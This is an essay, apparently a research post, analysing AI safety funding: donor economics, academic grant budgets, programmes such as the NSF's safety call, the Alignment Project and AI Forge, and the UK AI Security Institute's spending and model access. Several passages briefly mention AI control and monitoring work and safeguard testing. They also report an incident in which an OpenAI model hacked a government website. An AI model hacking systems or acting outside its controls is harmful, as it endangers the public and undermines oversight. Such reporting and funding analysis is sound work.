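Small gifts cost more to raise per dollar. If a researcher who costs $300,000 a year spends a month on an appeal, $25,000 of work is lost. That is a quarter of the proceeds if the appeal raises $100,000, but only about 1.4% if it raises $1.8 million. Public appeals therefore suit organisations that already have a following. But an appeal can also explain the work to people who might later join it, and writing proposals for foundations takes time too.

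Income from the public is also volatile, and much of it arrives in the last week of the year. Many donors should be a steadier source than one, because they don't all change their minds together. But many AI safety donors work in technology or hold cryptocurrency, so they can lose money at the same time, as the Long-Term Future Fund found in 2022. Rich funders have the same problem. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes Coefficient's warning that much of the funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets".

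The hardest objection to answer is that most donors can't judge technical research. *We need unhobbled donors* concedes that most potential donors aren't ready to make complex grants alone, and calls for better advisers. It also warns against pooled funds, because they average out their donors' views. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because a donor who follows the same advisers as everyone else will mostly back projects that large funders already like, where displacement is most likely.

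Donors who do want to learn have little to read because, as a commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* pointed out, most reasoning about grants happens in private. Specialising may help them. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* argues that spreading money across several worldviews makes sense for a budget the size of Open Philanthropy's, but less so for an individual. Someone who works in machine learning and supports only the topic they know might choose as well as a professional who covers fifty.

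The growth of large funders has raised a more basic doubt about whether small donors still matter. The best-documented case is in global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient's commitment was about as large as all the grants GiveWell expected to make that year.

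In a discussion of the *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, one commenter suggested that other donors were now free to support something else. Another replied that this assumed GiveWell's total was fixed, when more money might let it make more grants. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* takes a middle position. GiveWell had lowered its standard from eight times its benchmark to six, so by GiveWell's own measure the last dollar now does about a quarter less good. The post argues that this is still good enough for people who give thousands, but that people who give millions should help build organisations that can use the coming money. The same could happen in AI safety, where a small gift would still pay for more research, but for a weaker project than before.

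Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that the AI safety grants it could recommend to outside funders were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. But Coefficient was recruiting donors at the time and didn't publish the calculation. The estimate also concerned large donors who get its personal advice, so it is little evidence of how cost-effective a $100 gift made without that advice would be.

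*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that individuals should leave research funding to institutions. It cites the $30 million that FAR.AI secured and the nearly $40 million that MATS received from Coefficient Giving. By contrast, the largest AI safety 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. Many foundations can't support such groups and others don't want the controversy, so the post argues that only individuals can fill the funding gap.

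Gifts to a 501(c)(4) aren't tax-deductible, so the post recommends giving an amount that would cost the donor the same as a deductible gift after tax. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so they could give $658,750 to a lobbying group instead. Smaller gifts can have no tax difference because, according to the post, donors get no deduction from 2026 on gifts up to 0.5% of their income. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 therefore loses no deduction by choosing the lobbying group.

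The post's evidence that established research organisations can raise tens of millions of dollars doesn't show that an unknown researcher can raise $16,500. A commenter also objected to dividing organisations by tax status, since several ordinary charities that do advocacy are short of money too. The same commenter's favourite lobbying group, ControlAI, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most small donors who found the argument convincing would have to give elsewhere.

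## What does an academic-sized grant pay for?

Most of an academic-sized grant pays for people. A small group at an American university might have a professor, one postdoc (a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate) and two doctoral students.

Some of the costs in this budget have published rates. The NSF pays its graduate fellows a stipend of $37,000 a year and gives their university $16,000 towards tuition and fees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, set the starting stipend for a postdoc at $61,008 in 2024. American universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and the NSF normally covers up to two more. The other figures are assumptions: a nine-month salary of $180,000, benefits worth 25% of the professor's and postdoc's pay, modest sums for travel and computing, and overhead of 55%, which is typical of a large research university.

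| Item | Cost for one year |
|---|---|
| Professor, two summer months | $40,000 |
| One postdoc | $61,000 |
| Stipends for two doctoral students | $74,000 |
| Benefits for the professor and postdoc | $25,000 |
| Tuition and fees for the students | $32,000 |
| Travel and publishing | $10,000 |
| Computing | $30,000 |
| Overhead | $132,000 |
| Total | $404,000 |

Overhead is the university's charge for buildings, administration and other shared costs. It usually doesn't apply to tuition, so the charge here is 55% of $240,000. It is still the largest item, at about a third of the total.

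So $400,000 a year pays for three junior researchers and a sixth of a professor. At the company rates in the first section ($300,000 to $600,000 per researcher), it would employ about one person. The students are still learning, though, and have classes to take.

The budget is probably on the low side, because a postdoc who knows machine learning can earn far more at a company. Every extra $10,000 of postdoc salary adds about $19,400 to the budget, including benefits and overhead.

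Private funders often refuse to pay full overhead. The Foresight Institute, which makes grants of $30,000 to $100,000 for AI safety and science, caps overhead at 10%, according to Manifund. The same group would cost the funder $296,000 under that cap, and the university would have to cover the other $108,000 or turn down the grant.

### Why $400,000 doesn't pay for experiments on the largest models

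If one high-end AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, the group's $30,000 buys 12,000 chip-hours, or about two months of continuous use of an eight-chip server. That is enough to study the internal workings of a medium-sized model that anyone can download, or to train such a model further and see how its behaviour changes.

The group could not train a large model from scratch. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train the biggest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Even if the group spent the whole $404,000 on computing and nothing on staff, it could afford about half of one percent of that.

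The other problem is access, which more money wouldn't solve. The companies with the most capable models mostly sell the models' outputs and keep their internal parameters private. A professor can pay to query such a model, but can't look inside it or rerun part of its training. NSF launched a programme called AI Forge with the US defence research agency DARPA in 2026, and DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, gave the division between companies and universities as a reason for it. Companies have the computing and the models, universities do the foundational research, and he argued that neither can easily do work that needs both.

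Some funders therefore supply computing on top of the grant. Applicants to AI Forge estimate how much computing they need but leave the cost of hardware and cloud services out of their main budget, and AI Forge sets no fixed limit per project. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has a $5 million safety fund that pays for queries to commercial models as well as researchers' hours. This support can save a grant more than the price of the computing, because universities can charge overhead on computing they buy with grant money. In the example budget, $30,000 of computing costs $46,500 with overhead.

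### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

The NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). A "foundation" project could get up to $800,000 over three years, and a "synergy" project up to $1.5 million over four. Five foundation projects and four synergy projects at the maximum would total exactly $10 million, the budget for one year.

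These grants were generous for the field. In computer security, NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) program offered up to $600,000 for three years or $1.2 million for four. But even the largest safety award, spread over its full term, came to $375,000 a year, slightly less than the example group costs. An $800,000 award came to $267,000 a year, roughly enough for the group without its postdoc.

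Some of the programme's funding was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which passed the money on to the projects. That is a quarter of the planned total, and totals of government spending on AI safety should exclude it.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of $991,000. Most were about machines that act in the physical world. Researchers at Princeton proposed a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. A University of Virginia project would generate rare but realistic traffic situations to find faults in driving software and fix them. Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems, and several other teams worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and may act dangerously while learning.

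Only two of the 11 projects were plainly about generative AI. A Harvard project sought mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois aimed to verify safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences. The $10.9 million round therefore paid for 11 AI safety research projects on a wide definition, but perhaps only these two on the narrow definition.

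The call had left room for more alignment work. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that projects should prevent, and suggested that some projects might need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic. It excluded defence against attackers, and also projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. My guess is that professors mostly apply with extensions of what they already do, as is common in science funding, and few of them did alignment in 2023. The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call.

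### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant fund that has a narrower purpose and a much smaller budget and staff than the institute itself. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million on 30 July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, or about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound.

Only two contributors have a published figure. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million that arrived between the launch and February, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* reported that Amazon Web Services offered £5 million in cloud credits at the launch. If the programme's total includes those credits, the two technology companies supply 39% of it, though from outside it looks like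 a government programme.

The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropic funds, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Outsiders don't know how much each backer gave, so they can't tell how much of the £27 million is public money.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That's at most 7.5% of all applications, but 59% of those shortlisted. AISI's *How to apply* set the first deadline for 10 September 2025 and first-stage results for a week later, which gave staff five working days to review what turned out to be more than 800 proposals. The awards followed in February, five months after the deadline.

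The two-stage process saves applicants a lot of work. If a first-stage application takes two days and a full proposal takes fifteen, 800 short applications and 101 full ones take about 3,100 days. If everyone had written a full proposal, as the NSF's safety programme required, the total would have been 12,000 days.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000, or about $600,000, enough to run the example group for a year and a half. If £5 million of the total is cloud credits, the average is about £83,000 in computing and £367,000 in other support. There's also some doubt about how much of the money is in grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as available through the fund, while the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later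 said that the first round had awarded it. Some of the support on offer is also investment in companies.

The money reached people who weren't already alignment researchers, which a government-backed call with a wide reach can do. For example, economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Among other things, they study whether making a system remember or forget gives its overseers a new way to shape its behaviour.

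Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It's hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. With theirs, the solutions should follow a known probability distribution, and the researchers want to find out whether that lets developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. They also plan to test the optimiser "at meaningful scale", which is why they need the computing.

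The recipients also include LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can read. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The UK AI Security Institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and it does not describe the advisory board as having a role in choosing them. Publishing how the fund handles overlaps between advisers and recipients would still help, since they are hard to avoid in a field this small.

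A second round was supposed to open in the summer of 2026. By August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out therefore had no second round to enter. The grants are less than a year old, and AISI's descriptions of the three projects cover their aims rather than results.

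### Schmidt Sciences and AI Forge

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, chose 27 AI safety projects to receive a total of $10 million. The average grant was $370,000, enough to fund the example group for 11 months. Another 21 projects, on systems that use more computing power while working out an answer, seem to have received awards in early 2026, but the foundation published no total.

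Its recent record is less reassuring for anyone planning a research group. Manifund found that three calls for proposals closed between May and August 2026 and no winners had been announced by 1 November, although decisions on two were due in the summer. The programme's head left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. One of the three calls, on the safety of many AI agents acting together, offers up to $10 million from five funders, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years.

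Students have lost a source of support too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has paused its doctoral fellowships and took no applications in autumn 2026.

AI Forge spends money much faster than any of these. It funds one-year university projects on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control, and making them resistant to attack. DARPA and the NSF run AI Forge with CAISI, which the program's page *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The same page also lists a fourth topic, assurance, which includes checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts.

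In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) described several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle was smaller, capping each award at $1.5 million for twelve months, including overhead. That is as much as the NSF's older programme paid over four years. It is also nearly four times the yearly cost of the example group, so a winning team would probably need several professors. The lead professor must spend at least 20% of their time on the project throughout the year. That is 2.4 months, more than the NSF would normally cover in summer pay, and the budget can include money to release professors from teaching.

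A team first sends a five-page abstract. If the programme's governing council likes it, the team presents the project at a "pitch day", and winners then negotiate a contract with Riverside Research, which administers the programme. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle. If all 129 participating institutions applied and six won awards, the success rate would be below 5%. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, though others can take part in different roles. This is a serious restriction in a subject with so many foreign students and postdocs.

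In August 2026 AI Forge listed no active projects. Applications for the second cycle, which again offered about $1.5 million per project, were due on 6 November. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of an American government press release, puts the programme's funding at $40 million but doesn't say over how many years. That would pay for at most 26 projects at $1.5 million each, if none of it went to computing or administration.

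How much of this counts as AI safety research is debatable. The section on control includes groundwork for keeping human authority over more capable future systems, which fits even a narrow definition. But the programme exists for national security, and DARPA hopes it will speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. Someone worried mainly about fast deployment might not count that part as safety spending. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post that circulated Marge's letter to researchers, took the more hopeful view that the programme would help alignment research reach government and military systems.

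### The programmes side by side

For contrast, the table includes grantmaking.ai, a small initiative hosted by Manifund. It gave away $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, in a round that closed in July 2026 and was open to people outside universities.

| Programme | Total | Awards | Average award | Length | Share of applicants funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | $10.9 million | 11 | $991,000 | Up to 3 or 4 years | No figure |
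| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | About 60 | £450,000 (about $600,000) | No figure | At most 7.5% |
| AI Forge | $40 million, period unknown | None active in August 2026 | Cap of $1.5 million | 1 year | No figure |
| grantmaking.ai | $1 million | 33 | $30,303 | No figure | 5.7% |

A grantmaking.ai award would fund the example group for less than four weeks. It can fund several months of work by an individual without a university's costs, so it looks trivial to a professor but important to someone between jobs.

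The two rounds with known success rates turned away well over 90% of applicants, but the share of good projects that went unfunded was probably smaller. Of the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai, 143 failed an initial screen and reviewers endorsed only 91. If all 33 winners came from those 91, 58 endorsed projects received no grant, and supporting them at the winners' average would have cost another $1.76 million. I think this is a better measure of unmet need than the 548 rejections, though reviewers may endorse fewer projects when they know money is short.

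### Do a few large grants achieve more than many small ones?

Researchers in other sciences have studied this question for longer. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, looked at university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared each researcher's funding with four measures of impact over four years: articles published, citations to those articles, citations to the most successful article, and the number of highly cited articles.

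Researchers with more money had more impact, but the relationship was weak and flattened at higher funding, so those with large grants had less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding rose did not predictably do better afterwards, and neither did those who held extra money from the country's medical research council. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders would probably get more from spreading money widely than from concentrating it on an elite.

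This was a correlation among people who already had funding. A committee may give more to researchers whose work is expensive, and expensive work can be worth doing even if it yields fewer papers. Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) came closer to measuring cause and effect by comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

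That sounds like a terrible return, but they suggest it's because researchers who missed out often found money elsewhere. The grant may well have paid for a lot of research that would have happened anyway, which is another form of the displacement problem from the previous section. This could apply to a well-known AI safety professor with several funders to choose from, but is less likely to apply to an economist whose only offer for alignment work came from AISI.

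The length and conditions of a grant may matter as much as its size. *Incentives and Creativity*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and fixed aims. The Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, though the institute's careful selection of scientists could explain some of the difference. The finding suggests a conflict in AI Forge's terms, which ask for high-risk research but also for a demonstration of results within a year. A year is also much shorter than the roughly five years of funding a doctoral student needs.

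None of these studies concerned AI, and all relied heavily on publications and citations. Those measures would miss an alignment result that a company adopts without citing it. More importantly, a biologist with half the money can often run half as many experiments, but half the computing needed to train a model may be useless.

The Alignment Project's numbers can show how much that matters. With the same £27 million, it could have funded all 101 shortlisted projects at £267,000 each instead of 60 at £450,000. Suppose that every project has a fixed cost *c* before it can learn anything, and that its output then grows with the square root of the remaining money, so that *n* grants of size *x* produce

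*n* × √(*x* − *c*)

The square root is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, and none of the studies above estimated it for AI safety. The table sets the output of the 60 larger grants at 100 and assumes that the extra 41 projects are as good as the rest.

| Fixed cost per project | 60 grants of £450,000 | 101 grants of £267,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 |
| £100,000 | 100 | 116 |
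| £200,000 | 100 | 87 |

With no fixed cost, smaller grants are clearly better. They would match larger grants even if the 41 additional projects were only 44% as productive as the original 60. With a fixed cost of £200,000, larger grants are better even if the additional projects are as productive as the original ones.

The best grant size depends on the kind of research. Theory, economics and work on small open models have low fixed costs, so a funder could reasonably make smaller grants for them and more of them. Training experiments need either a large grant or access to somebody else's computers. A shared pool of computing moves projects from the bottom row of the table towards the top, which makes smaller grants worthwhile for more kinds of work. It doesn't help projects whose fixed cost is mostly an engineer's salary.

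## What has Britain's government budget bought?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs more than 100 technical staff and gives them time on public supercomputers, so it can take on work that is too big for most academic grants. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its funding is one line in the department's budget.

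DSIT gave AISI £66 million for the financial year that began in April 2025 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The drop to £60 million was a 9% cut before inflation. AISI's £60 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget. The National Measurement System, which looks after the country's standards for mass, time and other quantities, gets more than twice as much as AISI.

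The press often reports two of these figures together. Mint's *AI oversight*, for example, credits AISI with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million is £60 million a year for four years, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan. The £66 million is for the year before those four. AISI was still advertising £66 million a year in June 2026, after the first £60 million year had started. Both annual figures could be right, since DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years.

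### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government promised AISI more funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the concern about AI at the time. Two days before the pledge, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

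HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the new AISI money as "an additional £120 million investment" but doesn't specify how many years it covers. The same announcement gives the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". Three years is plausible for AISI too, because DSIT's existing plan has three full years left after the current one, but two years is possible if ministers want a faster expansion. The table assumes that the new money starts in April 2027 and is added to the planned £60 million.

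| Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 taskforce, if its money lasted until March 2025 | £100 million | about £50 million |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66 million |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in 2025 | £240 million | £60 million |
| With the extra £120 million spread over three years | £300 million | £100 million |
| With the extra £120 million spread over two years | £240 million | £120 million |

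If the increase covers three years, AISI's budget rises by two-thirds to about $133 million a year. If it covers two, the budget doubles to about $160 million a year, then falls back to £60 million (about $80 million) in 2029/30 unless a later government renews the increase.

Most of the rest of the package falls outside AI safety research. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total for AI at more than £700 million, but this includes investment in British AI companies. The security measures add up to £479 million, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presumably rounds to £500 million. AISI gets a quarter of that. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)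 lists £154 million for cyber defence.

The remaining £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to detect AI systems acting outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. This is close to AI safety, but much of it will be operational work rather than research. A count of British government money for AI safety should therefore include the £120 million and possibly some of the £40 million, but exclude most of the rest.

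### Staff, testing and grants

The AI Security Institute describes its staff, grants and computing but doesn't say what share of the budget each takes. Dividing the £66 million budget by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, or about $880,000, well above the $600,000 at the top of McAleese's range for company researchers. This overstates spending per technical employee because the budget also covers policy, operations and strategy teams, outside contracts and grants, and the Institute's "100+" technical staff may mean a good deal more than 100.

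In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised research and engineering jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000. This included a technical allowance on top of the normal civil-service salary for the grade, which made up more than half the pay at the top of the range. AISI therefore pays its specialists far more than other civil servants of the same rank, though experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much.

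A researcher on £105,000, the middle of the range, costs about £150,000 once pension contributions and employer's tax are included. A hundred such people cost £15 million, or a quarter of a £60 million budget. If AISI also has 100 other staff who cost £100,000 each, its total staff bill would be £25 million, leaving more than half the budget for everything else.

Testing can use up a lot of the budget. AISI published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, with nearly 77,000 participants. If each received £5, the participants alone cost about £385,000. Testers also have to pay for computing, build realistic computer networks for a model to attack, and hire specialists to write tasks. The budget also funds grants, mainly through the Alignment Project.

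Some of this spending helps people outside government. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted AISI's tools.

### What the state supplies besides money

AISI has priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so the full sum shouldn't be counted as part of its budget. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 AI chips. The government chose it as a national AI research resource in 2023, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. If AISI used a tenth of the chips all year, the time would be worth about $12 million (£9 million) at the last section's assumed rate of $2.50 per chip per hour. That would be a useful addition to a £60 million budget,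 but a large donor could pay for the same amount of computing time.

A donor would find it harder to provide links to the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in June 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes plans for AISI to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the national security community. Staff with security clearance can learn what real attackers can do, which helps them judge whether a model's advice would make an attack easier. But Mint reports that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so other safety researchers may never learn some of what they find.

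AISI also tests models before companies release them, so developers can fix faults before the public can exploit them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI got early access to Mythos, a model Anthropic at first restricted because of its cyber abilities.

Finally, AISI has the attention of ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In November 2026, AISI's directors briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had asked for the letter, which a donor couldn't have arranged, even by paying someone to write one. He quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and he wants an international agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

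### Could a donor have paid for the same test?

In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters for safety because a company can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

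| What the state can supply | Did the comparison need it? |
|---|---|
| Priority computing | Probably not. Four servers with eight chips each would cost about $58,000 for a month |
| Security clearance | Not to run the tests, though it may have helped in writing realistic tasks |
| Access to unreleased models | Not for the main result, because the closed models had been out for months |
| A standing team | Yes, since measuring how the gap changed took repeated tests |

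A donor-funded group with skilled security researchers and enough money to keep testing for more than a year could have done most of this. The nonprofit METR already does comparable work on other skills.

The commercial versions of closed models often refuse to help with hacking, which lowers their scores even on attacks they could carry out. Open models would then look closer to the frontier than they are. To avoid this, testers need companies to provide versions with weaker safeguards. Government officials may get these versions more easily, but companies can give the same access to a nonprofit such as METR, which has tested some models before release.

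AISI's evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon, under way in October 2026, depends much more on access. An outside group couldn't have started it without Google's agreement. The state's advantage is greatest when judging an answer requires classified knowledge, for example about weapons, because private money can't pay for that part of the work.

### How much of the budget goes to making AI safe?

Testing can show that a model is dangerous without making it safer. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas. Two, alignment and control, aim directly at making AI systems safe. Three mostly measure risks from AI's help with cyber attacks, its ability to act autonomously, and its influence over people. Work on safeguards does some of both, because testers look for ways around a company's protections, and the company can then fix the weaknesses they find. The last, societal resilience, aims to prepare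 society for AI.

A rough estimate has to start from these areas. Suppose that each year AISI spends £5 million of its £60 million on alignment grants and divides the other £55 million, including overheads, among its research teams in proportion to their size.

| Assumption about the teams | Spending on making systems safe | Share of £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| The other five teams are each twice as large as the alignment and control teams | £14 million | 24% |
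| All seven teams are the same size | £21 million | 35% |
| All are the same size, and half of the safeguards work counts | £25 million | 41% |

The best single guess is about 30%, or £18 million a year, because AISI started as a testing body and its testing teams are probably larger. Most of the other £42 million goes to measuring risk. If AISI published the number of people in each team, those figures could easily show that this estimate is wrong.

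The division is less sharp than it looks in the table. AISI's research agenda, as quoted in Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, describes finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and then sharing ways to reduce the risk. A company that fixes a fault after one of AISI's tests has a safer product, so nearly all of the £60 million would count under the wide definition of safety research.

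The new money may shift the budget further towards testing. HM Treasury mentions testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but not alignment. Ministers are also giving AISI extra work. Downing Street wants it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and is offering AISI's expertise to other countries. If the budget reaches £100 million and spending on alignment and control stays at £18 million, their share will fall to 18%.

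AISI's own assessment is a good argument against letting that happen. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's letter to the prime minister, which says that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. More tests could track how quickly that problem is growing, but somebody also has to develop better techniques.

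### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

A larger share of Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme, pays for developing such techniques. ARIA announced the programme in 2024, and Transformer noted that its budget was much larger than the £15 million first announced for the Alignment Project.

The original design relied on a "gatekeeper". Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for balancing a power grid. The gatekeeper has a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a blackout. It allows the plan only if it can prove that the risk stays below an agreed limit, in a form that a separate program can check. Engineers could then rely on the proof without trusting the AI system that made the plan.

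A proof about a mathematical model of the grid applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate. This problem is manageable for equipment that engineers already simulate well, but it's far harder for a general assistant that talks to people, because nobody has a precise model of how people will respond or a complete statement of what would harm them.

ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for the machine-learning part. It seems to have dropped that award in late 2025 and moved the programme towards the mathematical tools, as general-purpose models were getting better at writing proofs on their own. The change makes sense if AI companies will develop that ability anyway, but it also makes the programme more dependent on systems from companies whose products it was meant to make trustworthy.

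If Safeguarded AI's £59 million lasts four years, that is about £15 million a year. With AISI's £18 million, British public funding for making AI systems safe would total about £33 million ($44 million) a year. ARIA could afford to spend more. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's yearly budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and Safeguarded AI's cost is less than 5% of the £1.22 billion ARIA will receive from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Outsiders may have trouble following how ARIA spends the money, because Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act.

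### Companies can refuse access

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that this threatens its whole approach, which is based on seeing the most advanced models before release.

In September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico's anonymous sources said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. That month AISI published a letter saying that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1. The letter confirms that AISI had no access to that model, but doesn't establish that the White House was the reason.

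On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement didn't name all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident about future access, but he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

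The government has resisted giving AISI legal powers. In July 2025, a minister, Feryal Clark, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd said much the same in the House of Lords in October. A health regulator can check how a hospital uses a model that is already on sale, but that doesn't help AISI, which needs to see the model before then.

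Pressure for a law has grown since then. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of powers over model access. Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

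The best argument for voluntary access is that companies may tell a partner more than they would tell a regulator. AISI says its close relationships give it privileged access to how companies develop their models. A law that made testing a condition of selling in Britain would probably give AISI access to the finished model, but perhaps not to the informal conversations. It also wouldn't cover a model that an American company uses only internally. And if the US government told a company to wait, the company might delay its British launch. Even so, a legal minimum looks better than relying on goodwill alone, since AISI could still offer closer cooperation to companies that wanted it.

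Extra money does little about this. With £120 million, AISI can hire more testers, but they can't test a model that they don't have.

### The new name and the pay gap

The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025. A critic in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the new remit explicitly excluded bias in AI systems, and warned that the government might neglect AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Sims, of a security trade magazine, that the institute had focused on security from the start. He described a new criminal misuse team as the next stage of that work.

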